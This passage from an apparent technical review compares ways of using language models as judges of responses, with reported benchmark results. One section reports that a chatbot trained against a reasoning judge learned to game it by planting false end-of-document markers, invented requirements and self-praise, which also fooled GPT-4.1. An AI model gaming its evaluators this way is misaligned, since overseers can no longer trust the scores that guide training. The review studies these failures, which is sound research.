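Li and colleagues used JEV's confidence to decide when to ask GPT-6 instead. Their program averages the confidence over both orders and accepts JEV's verdict if the average is at least 0.9. They chose this threshold on 96 pairs and then applied it to 1,610 new ones.

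| Test set | JEV alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. On JudgeBench it came within a point of GPT-6 but cut the cost by only a third. In a live test on 570 pairs from two other collections, with thresholds set on 100 labelled pairs from each, the combination scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6. JEV alone scored 76.1%, and the combination escalated 74% of the pairs.

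The threshold did not always generalize. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same selection method gave a threshold of 0.7, and the combination scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from JudgeBench.

Escalation also fails when the second judge makes the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested JEV on a different task, checking single responses against written criteria. When JEV was confidently wrong, three cheaper language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with the threshold chosen in hindsight, escalating to these models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. On JudgeBench, however, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. JudgeBench has verified answers that a stronger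 model can work out. Many of the criteria in the other study called for ratings, and human raters may follow conventions that no model has seen.

JEV is one company's product, but open models can get similar results. Li and colleagues ran 21 open models with the same kind of output, and six came within sampling error of JEV's accuracy. Nine models built on Qwen3.8-27B and tuned to give such verdicts scored between 85.2% and 89.0%, higher than the 83.5% obtained from the untuned model's label probabilities.

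### Costs and limits

Direct verdicts are attractive mainly because the judge writes almost nothing. JEV had a median response time of 0.15 seconds and cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with 1.89 seconds and $12.18 for GPT-6. Part of the cost difference comes from the models' prices rather than the format.

Any judge can give its most likely verdict, but the average and both letter corrections need the probabilities, which some providers don't return. In 2023, GPT-3.5's interface returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe by sampling 100 answers per question and using each answer's share as an estimate of its probability. This gives up the saving from a short output. Asking the judge to state its confidence takes less computation but is less reliable. Radharapu and colleagues tested six judges on JudgeBench, all of which reasoned before answering, and found average gaps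 of 11 to 26 points between stated confidence and accuracy. They also note that corrections based on one token's probability don't transfer to judges that write out their reasoning.

A direct verdict comes with no reasoning for a developer to inspect. Asking for an explanation afterwards doesn't solve this, because the model conditions the explanation on the verdict it has already given. If it assigned A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49, it will justify choosing A and leave out the case for B.

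The format also gives the judge no room to work out an answer, because a model does a limited amount of computation before each token and a one-token verdict leaves no intermediate steps to build on. JEV's errors fit this pattern. JEV and GPT-6 both scored at least 99% on pairs of programs with a visible bug, but JEV trailed by 21 points on coding problems that required tracing what the program does. On logic puzzles, JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%. A member of the research team, who could not see the gold labels or the verdicts, reviewed the JudgeBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed. GPT-6 was right on all 27 of the reasoning questions that had a clear answer.

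## Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes before giving its verdict can work through the task first, which it can't do in a direct verdict format. Developers can prompt it to explain its reasoning or solve the problem first. They can also use thinking mode, a setting that makes the model reason before its visible reply, often without showing that reasoning to the user.

The choice between explaining first and solving first matters most on questions with a right answer. A judge that explains first can discuss tone, detail and layout without establishing which candidate is correct, while a judge that solves the problem first has to arrive at an answer. Thinking mode leaves the approach to the model, which may solve the problem, compare the candidates or do both. Developers can also combine the methods by giving a model in thinking mode an explanation-first or solve-first prompt.

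### Why the order matters

Let x be the prompt, e the explanation and v the verdict. If the explanation comes first, the probability of the whole output is

p(e | x) × p(v | x, e)

If the verdict comes first, it is

p(v | x) × p(e | x, v)

In the second formula, the verdict depends only on the prompt, so the judge gives a direct verdict and then generates extra tokens to justify it.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) made this argument against prompts that put the conclusion first. Its own template puts the explanation first, followed by a score for each response. The method samples this output k times, so each response gets k scores, each preceded by a separate explanation. The paper lists Zheng and colleagues among those who put the conclusion first, but their published MT-Bench template puts the explanation first.

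Putting the reasoning before the verdict in the visible reply matters most for models that do not reason beforehand. If a model has already reasoned at length in thinking mode, its verdict depends on that reasoning even when the verdict is in the first line of the reply.

### The MT-Bench maths test

In the best-known early test of reasoning in judges, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 judgments, and a judgment counted as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, where it explained its judgment before giving a verdict, 6 times when it first solved the problem itself, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference answer.

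In one question, a customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295, both wrong. GPT-4, judging with the default prompt, first stated that the second candidate was correct. It then worked out all three products correctly but wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered 280.

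GPT-4's output ended with the official verdict, a letter in brackets, as the prompt required. But its first sentence already contained the choice, so the arithmetic came after the decision and could only confirm or contradict it. A prompt that asks for an explanation first does not prevent a judge from starting the explanation with its conclusion.

GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a logic question. In the question, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the user asks whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Both candidate answers were no, which is wrong. GPT-4 called both accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation, although it answered correctly when given the question alone.

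The solve-first prompt targets this kind of error but has its own weakness. Another question asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when x is strictly between −15 and 5, so the solutions are the integers from −14 to 4, and there are 4 − (−14) + 1 = 19 of them. The first candidate answered 19 with no working. The second gave a full derivation and listed the integers from −14 to 4, but miscounted them as 20.

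GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem independently first. Its solution repeated the second candidate's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and it then marked the correct candidate wrong. When solving the problem on its own, it had split it differently, counted ten integers from −5 to 4 and nine from −14 to −6, and reached 19.

The judge writes its solution with both candidates already in view, even though the prompt tells it to work independently. In the notation above, the solution is part of e, and e depends on everything in x. If a candidate contains a fluent derivation, the judge is more likely to follow the same steps, including any errors. The reference method avoids this because the judge answers the question in a separate prompt without the candidates.

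The failure rates are dated, since they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They also cover only ten questions, and the difference between 6 and 3 failures is too small to rank the last two methods. The count measures false endorsements, which are not always wrong verdicts. In the bookstore case, neither candidate was right, so there was no correct winner to choose. The inequality case is more serious because the copied error changed the winner.

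### How reasoning narrows the distribution

Reasoning can also discard information about the judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge would give candidate A a probability of 0.60 in a direct verdict between A and B. If it explains first, perhaps 60% of the explanations it could write favour A and lead to a probability of 0.99 for A, while the other 40% favour B and lead to 0.01. Averaged over these explanations, A still gets about 0.60. But a program that runs the judge once gets only 0.99 or 0.01, and neither number shows that the judge could easily have favoured the other candidate.

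*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this effect by the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities, which is 0.5 when the judge is evenly split between two verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two candidates, reasoning lowered the average standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on RewardBench and from 0.114 to 0.012 on MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B was less certain than GPT-4o, but its average also fell with reasoning, from 0.318 to 0.215 on RewardBench.

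A narrow distribution does the most harm when a program averages the probabilities, as in the methods for direct verdicts described earlier, because the average then adds little information beyond the most likely verdict. The study's results fit this account. When judges scored one response at a time on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the program averaged the probabilities, but by only 1.4 points when it took the most likely score.

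Prompts without reasoning won 30 of 40 comparisons in the study when the program averaged the probabilities. All 40 comparisons involved numerical scores, which limits how far the result generalizes. In half of them, the judge scored one response at a time, and in the other half it saw both candidates and scored each one. When the judge had to name the better candidate instead, reasoning usually helped.

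| Judge | Choice, RewardBench | Choice, MT-Bench | Two scores, RewardBench | Two scores, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% → 90.5% | 87.3% → 85.9% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 86.3% → 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% → 68.6% | 80.0% → 76.5% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 82.3% → 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% → 59.1% | 73.5% → 65.5% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% → 48.8% | 75.4% → 33.4% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 78.3% → 80.9% |

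*Accuracy with averaged probabilities, first with reasoning and then without it.*

Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases in the two columns for choices, where the only gain was for GPT-4o on RewardBench. The small models depended heavily on reasoning. In the two columns for scores, removing it raised accuracy in seven of eight cases, mostly by small amounts.

The study suggests that giving each candidate its own score already serves as an intermediate step. A small judge has to process two long texts before it can compare them, and scoring them one after the other may be enough. A developer who can read the judge's probabilities could therefore ask for two scores and skip the explanation. The study generated only one explanation per prompt, so it did not test whether sampling several would recover the lost spread.

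### SAGE: removing the rationale

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how explanations affect consistency using SAGE, a test suite that needs no gold labels. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easier set, the answers to each question come from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash and are much closer in quality. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, and the main measure is the share of pairs with an order flip.

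Thirteen judges first used a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, then one that allowed only the verdict.

| Judge | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
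| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

*Order flips with an explanation, then without one, for six of the 13 judges. Lower is better.*

Without the explanation, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easier set. On the harder set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The figures only partly support this. On the harder set, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini gained the most consistency from dropping the explanation, but both were among the three least consistent judges when they wrote one.

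Another possible cause is that the candidates are close in quality. When two answers are nearly equal, a judge can find a point in favour of either, and an explanation commits it to whichever point it writes first. The paper did not test this. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also reasoning models, so banning explanations may have removed only the visible part of their reasoning.

SAGE measures consistency, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly. Feng and colleagues found that models whose verdicts changed more often when the answers were swapped also tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. This correlation across models does not establish that a prompt change that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

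The study also had the judge write a list of criteria once for each question, before giving any verdicts, and apply it to all 15 pairs. This reduced order flips by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to limiting what they call situational preference, a tendency to judge the same question by different criteria depending on which answers are shown. This can happen when the judge writes a new explanation for each pair. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high also made it more consistent, though Feng and colleagues describe the improvement as minor.

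### Thinking mode in judges used for training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without thinking mode, then used them to train other models. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b as gold labels and measured how often a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, gave the same verdict on a pair.

| Qwen3-8B judge | Without thinking | With thinking |
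|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training on gpt-oss-120b's judgments | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Thinking mode added about 5 points in both rows. The first row is the cleaner comparison because only the setting changed. In the second row, the judge without thinking learned from the verdicts alone, while the judge with thinking also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. All four figures measure agreement with gpt-oss-120b, so a judge that copied its mistakes would score well.

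Longer reasoning also helped. In a related test, Qwen3-8B judges scored single responses after training on short, medium or long reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. Their own reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Going from medium to long reasoning used almost five times as many tokens and raised agreement by about 3 points.

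Liu and colleagues then used pairwise judges to train Llama-3.1-8B. The model wrote several responses to each instruction, the judge compared them, and each response earned a reward equal to its share of wins. Training with the non-thinking judge improved the model's results with that judge but worsened them when gpt-oss-120b evaluated the responses. The model trained with the thinking judge achieved very strong results in gpt-oss-120b's evaluation.

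But the chatbot had learned to plant text aimed at the judge, not to write better. It added false end-of-document markers, made up requirements that its own response met, and praised itself repeatedly. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and tended to treat the made-up requirements as the user's own. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

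The attack worked on both gpt-oss-120b and the smaller judge used in training, even though both reasoned before judging. Reasoning made the smaller judge behave more like the larger one, so its weaknesses better matched the larger one's. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* directly compares Qwen 3 judges with thinking on and off, but such tests use fixed pairs, in which no candidate has adapted to the judge.

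### RTLC: a staged prompt

A judge could write many different explanations for the same comparison, so sampling several and combining them should recover some of what a single run loses. *RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (Morandi, 2026) builds a prompting method on this idea and tests it on JudgeBench with one judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The method first gives the judge the pair with instructions to study the material, explain the topic to someone who does not know it, look for gaps in the explanation, and simplify it. The judge answers this prompt ten times, with some randomness, and ends each answer with a verdict. The same model then reads the question and all ten answers, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and gives the final verdict.

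| Method | Accuracy on 350 pairs |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 64.6% |
| Teaching prompt, one answer | 74.0% |
| Teaching prompt, majority of ten | 77.7% |
| Teaching prompt, critique of ten | 78.6% |

Two-thirds of the gain came from the first step. The baseline prompt told the judge to reply with only a letter, so the 9.4 points reflect the benefit of any reasoning as much as the benefit of teaching. In a trial on 50 pairs, three other reasoning prompts, including a plain request to think step by step, scored 3 to 7 points below the teaching prompt, a difference of about two to four verdicts. Morandi also estimates that a stricter output format alone accounts for around 3 points. Adding a request for self-critique to a single run of the teaching prompt lowered the score to 70.4%.

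The value of the last step is uncertain because the reported numbers conflict. A rise from 77.7% to 78.6% is three pairs out of 350. But Morandi also reports that the critique and the majority disagreed on 24 pairs, with the critique right on 18 and the majority on 6, which would be a net gain of 12.

The paper's output-token figures are also inconsistent. It says the full method uses about 47 times as many output tokens as a direct verdict, but its reported averages, about 6,500 tokens and 5 tokens, give a factor of 1,300. It also says a single answer to the teaching prompt uses about four times as many output tokens as a direct verdict, but the same averages give a factor of 96. The difference in time is smaller because the ten answers can run at once. The full method takes 13 seconds per pair, and a direct verdict takes 1.2.

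Morandi counts one verdict per pair, so the results cannot be compared with the stricter scores Tan and colleagues report for the same benchmark. Morandi tested no other judge or benchmark.

Morandi inspected the 75 pairs that the full method still got wrong. In about a quarter, one program had the expected test results written into it, and all ten answers missed this because the judge read the code without running it. In another quarter, the judge preferred the longer or more polished response. Voting only corrects errors that vary from one explanation to the next, so it cannot fix an error that every explanation shares.

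### Do the reasons reveal what drove the verdict?

Developers often value explanations as a record of why the judge chose a response. Morandi recommends keeping the critique in an audit log for legal and compliance review. The accuracy of such a record depends partly on whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict. In one of Morandi's examples, a judge asked for a direct verdict chose the wrong response to a question about the law of evidence. When asked for its reasoning afterwards, it cited that response's confident closing sentence. That sentence may have caused the choice, but an explanation written after the verdict cannot confirm it.

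An explanation written before the verdict is more likely to reflect the reasons for it, since the verdict depends on the explanation. But bias can affect the explanation too. If a candidate's length or position makes the judge more likely to praise it, that praise leads to a favourable verdict. The explanation will then refer to depth or clarity, with the bias left out. In the bookstore example, the explanation justifies the verdict with an incorrect sum. GPT-4 most likely favoured $295 because that number was in the prompt, but this reason is missing from the explanation.

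Readers cannot easily detect such cases from the text. The MT-Bench labelers mostly found GPT-4's explanations reasonable even after voting the other way, so the explanations were plausible but may not have been accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell if its answer is right. They looked at answers to questions rather than verdicts on pairs, but the reader's task is much the same.

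In one experiment, 19 undergraduates checked answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but they did not help. For language models that had to respond without reasoning first, justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification is most useful to a reader who could not have checked the answer alone.

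Across five test sets, the most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest for the usefulness of their justifications, mainly because they gave convincing reasons for wrong answers. Training on human preferences can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu3.1-8B through its training and looked at wrong answers that model raters had accepted without seeing a justification. Seeing the justification led the raters to reject 71.7% of these answers before preference training and 60.2% after it.

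Changing one feature of the input and running the judge again is a more reliable way to find out what drove a verdict than reading the judge's explanation. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 praised whichever answer came first as more detailed, even when the order was swapped. Either explanation would have looked sound to a reader who saw only one of them.

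## Reference answers in the prompt

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict still depends on that reasoning, which may be wrong or copied from a candidate's answer. A reference answer gives the judge something else to check the candidates against.

### How the method works

The developer obtains a reference answer to the question, adds it to the prompt and tells the judge how to use it, for instance by comparing each candidate's facts or final result with those in the reference. The judge then gives its verdict, either directly or after an explanation.

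The judge can write the reference in a separate call, or the developer can get it from a stronger model or a person. A reference is blind if its writer saw the question but neither candidate answer.

A blind reference cannot pick up a candidate's mistake, as GPT-4's solve-first answer did in the MT-Bench inequality problem.

However, a reference answer is limited by its author's knowledge. If a judge cannot solve a problem, asking it again in a separate prompt will probably produce another wrong solution, and a wrong candidate answer may happen to match it. The reference adds knowledge only if it comes from an author more knowledgeable than the judge.

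### A blind reference from the judge itself

BAER (Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing), a 2026 system from Li and colleagues, chooses a judging method for each combination of test set and judge model. For Qwen 3-8B on JudgeBench, it uses three calls. The model first solves the question without seeing either candidate, which produces a blind reference. In two separate calls, it then reads each candidate with the reference and answers Y or N.

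For each candidate t, the program computes

v(t) = p(Y) / (p(Y) + p(N))

and then the score

log[v(a) / (1 − v(a))] − log[v(b) / (1 − v(b))]

A positive score favours a. If v(a) is 0.8 and v(b) is 0.6, the score is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so a wins. Swapping the candidates only changes the sign, which rules out position bias. However, the two candidates never appear in the same prompt, so this method is closer to scoring than to pairwise comparison.

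On 246 test pairs, the blind reference reached 70.7% accuracy, up from 60.2% for an earlier version of BAER, which picked one of several judging methods for each pair. Among ordinary prompts, a direct verdict scored 58.5% and chain of thought 66.7%. Chain of thought is the fairer comparison because it also lets the model work through the problem before judging. The blind reference beat it by 4 points, or about ten pairs, which is not statistically significant.

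The 4,096-token limit on the model's solutions may also have been too low. In development, 198 of 374 solutions reached it, so many of the references were probably incomplete.

### RefEval and RefMatch

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave reference answers written by GPT-4o to 11 weaker judges, all open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared 1,385 human-labeled pairs of responses in both orders. The pairs came from five datasets: the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries that must follow specific instructions) and HREF (general instructions that come with human-written responses).

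The team wrote two prompts that explain in detail how to use the reference. RefEval presents the reference as an example of a correct and effective response. The judge must check the candidates' facts against it, work out why it succeeds, and consider how closely each candidate matches it. In RefMatch, the judge's goal is to choose the candidate more similar to the reference, although shared words or formatting do not count if a candidate fails to follow the instruction. Under both prompts, the judge outputs only its choice.

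| Prompt | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no reference | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Added rules, no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Reference, little guidance | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| RefMatch | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| RefEval | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

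*Average accuracy of the 11 judges in percent, from Shi and colleagues.*

Adding a reference with little guidance gained only 1.7 points over the plain prompt, while RefEval gained 6.8. But RefEval also adds rules about accuracy and brevity. The "added rules" prompt, which has the same rules but no reference, is therefore a better comparison. It scored 73.7% and RefEval scored 79.1%, a gain of 5.4 points.

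Even this gain may not come entirely from the reference's content. RefEval has an additional rule that discourages content beyond the reference. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the wrong candidate is often the more elaborate one, so a judge could do better there by simply penalising extra material. Testing RefEval without that rule would show how much it contributes. More rules do not always help, since adding a list of LLMBar-style rules to RefEval reduced average accuracy to 75.2%.

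The weakest judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral-7B rose from 47.0% with the plain prompt to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly better with the added rules alone (83.3%) than with RefEval (82.4%).

When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval scored 87.6% and the plain prompt 86.9%. RefMatch scored 84.6%, so judging by similarity to the reference was worse than using the plain prompt. These results fit the idea that a reference helps mainly when its author is more knowledgeable than the judge.

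GPT-4o was more accurate with the plain prompt than any of the 11 weaker judges with RefEval, so a developer with access to it could use it as the judge. The main reason to use it only for writing references is cost, because one reference serves every pair of responses to the same question. In a training experiment, Shi and colleagues collected 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3 for about $40 and used them in 600,000 comparisons.

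In that experiment, Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate the references, then judged its own responses and trained on the verdicts. It scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard with references in the judging prompt, compared with 67.5 and 53.8 without them. GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks, so the measured gains depend on those judges being reliable.

### Weaker references and human corrections

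References from weaker models still helped a little. The team gave two of the judges references from Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Tulu-2 (7 billion).

| Judge | No reference | Tulu-2 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.0% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

*Average accuracy on four of the five datasets, with RefEval where there is a reference, from Shi and colleagues.*

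Tulu-2's references made almost no difference to the larger judge. Some of Qwen's 2-point gain may come from the extra instructions in RefEval, since the prompt changed along with the reference.

To test human references, one of the researchers corrected GPT-4o's references for 23 pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar, seeing only the instruction and GPT-4o's draft, not the candidate responses. With these references, RefEval's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, from 86.7% to 88.6% with GPT-4.1, from 79.9% to 81.8% with Qwen-2.5-72B and from 82.8% to 84.6% with Llama-3.1-70B.

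The team's choice of pairs favours GPT-4o. It had judged all 23 wrongly with its own references, so new references could fix errors but had little chance of causing any. Its gain of 1.6 points is about five pairs out of 319, so most of the 23 errors probably remained. The similar gains for the other three judges are better evidence that the corrections helped, because the team did not choose the pairs based on those judges' mistakes.

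References also increased agreement among the 11 judges. Any two agreed on 81.4% of pairs with RefEval, compared with 76.6% with the reference-free prompt. Some of the increase comes from higher accuracy. But judges given the same reference can also repeat its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge's own knowledge affects the value of a reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April affects the accounts to 31 December, given a payment of $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The accounting rule spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so the expense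 for nine months is $7,875. A judge without knowledge of this rule might accept a response that gives the $3,000 already paid.

The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Dropping the ambiguous cases left 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Five of the models then judged the pairs, reasoning before each verdict. The researchers ran each judge five times with the responses in each order and took the majority verdict for that order. If the winner changed between orders, they counted the result as a tie.

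The judges had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: none / own / human | Answered incorrectly: none / own / human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
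| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

*Agreement with the experts (kappa) with no reference, the judge's own reference and a human reference, from Krumdick and colleagues.*

Judges' own references raised agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer. They helped none of the judges on questions they could not answer, and lowered agreement for four of the five. These drops are mostly within the margin of error, but they are consistent with a judge repeating its mistake in the reference and then checking the candidates against that reference. Human references raised agreement for every judge on both kinds of question, and by much more on the questions the judge had got wrong.

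This makes an average over a whole test set misleading. If a judge can answer most of the questions, the reference answers it writes will look useful overall, but they will still fail on the hardest questions, which often matter most for comparing strong models.

People don't always have to write the references themselves. Krumdick and colleagues also tested references written by GPT-4o that human experts had marked as correct. Across all five judges, agreement with the experts was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human-written ones and 0.46 with none. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, and the team concludes that checking a model's references is usually enough. But these results cover only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and someone still has to correct the model's wrong answers.

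### Wrong references

Unchecked references can contain many errors. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's 40 reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning. Many later studies used MT-Bench as published, so some of their judges may have checked candidates against these faulty references.

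To measure the damage, the team edited correct references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. With these references, the judges' agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 on the same questions without a reference. A random reference from another question did no harm, with agreement at 0.50. The judges apparently disregarded unrelated text, but nearly correct solutions misled them into rejecting correct responses.

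The judges did not always follow the wrong references. When they accepted a response that contradicted one, it was usually because of a reasoning error, such as stating that the response and the reference agreed. In some cases, though, the judge identified the reference as wrong in its output and graded the response correctly.

### Ignored references

A judge's tendency to overrule a reference is a problem when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. This can happen when a fact has changed since the judge's training, or when a test deliberately uses made-up facts. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 13 judges handle such conflicts. The judges marked single answers, not pairs, as correct or incorrect according to the reference.

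The team took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each reference answer with a different one. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the dataset. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new one might be someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. For each question, the judges graded one candidate that matched the original reference and one that matched the new reference. A judge that follows the reference it is given should accept only the matching candidate, whether that reference is the original or the new one.

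| Judge | Original reference | Random swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

*Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from Lee and colleagues.*

GPT-4o's 49.8% is about what a judge would score here by rejecting every candidate, while a judge that relied only on its own beliefs would score close to 0%. The most common error in the study was indeed to reject an answer that matched the swapped reference. A pairwise judge has to choose between two candidates, so it might still pick the matching one even if it believes both are wrong, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

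Several results support the explanation that the judges favor their own knowledge over the reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer. Drops were larger when the new reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge is less likely to have a firm belief. This last result is reassuring, because judges most need to defer to the reference on those questions.

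GPT-5 hardly shows this weakness, losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset, although Lee and colleagues call it consistent across models. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also did far better than the ordinary version, though it still lost 13.8 points on SciQ. Model size alone made no consistent difference.

Changing GPT-4o's prompt helped only partly. On SciQ, accuracy dropped by 48.7 points after a random swap. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points, but asking for reasoning first increased it to 66.2. Since accuracy with the original reference cannot exceed 100%, accuracy after the swap was at most 33.8% with reasoning first. The judge must therefore have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference, as well as rejecting ones that matched it. With plausible swaps, asking for reasoning first instead reduced the drop on all four datasets.

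Wrong references misled the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested in *No Free Labels*, but the judges that Lee and colleagues tested in *Judging Against the Reference* ignored them. The kind of error probably explains much of this apparent disagreement. Krumdick and colleagues put subtle mistakes into long solutions to difficult problems, where a judge had little reason to trust its own view. Lee and colleagues found the largest failures when the reference gave an obviously wrong answer to a question about familiar facts.

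Krumdick and colleagues also score a judge on whether it is right about the response, while Lee and colleagues score it on whether it follows the reference. A developer has to decide which of these they want from the judge. If the references have been carefully checked or contain newer information than the judge has, the developer should state in the prompt that they override the judge's own knowledge. If a model wrote the references and nobody checked them, the judge should be free to disagree.

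### Questions with many good answers

A correct reference can also mislead the judge. There are many good ways to end a story or plan a holiday, and a judge that compares candidates with one of them may penalise a response just for being different. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by basing the reference on the candidates. It picks one of the two at random and has a model revise it, using the other as guidance, with a warning in the prompt that the guidance may be imperfect. The revised text then serves as the reference.

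They compared this method with a blind reference and with no reference, using GPT-4 as both author and judge.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% (10.3%) | 70.9% (20.0%) | 72.6% (17.9%) |
| Blind | 81.5% (6.5%) | 67.7% (22.2%) | 79.9% (11.2%) |
| Revised candidate | 83.0% (5.9%) | 72.9% (19.9%) | 79.0% (7.9%) |

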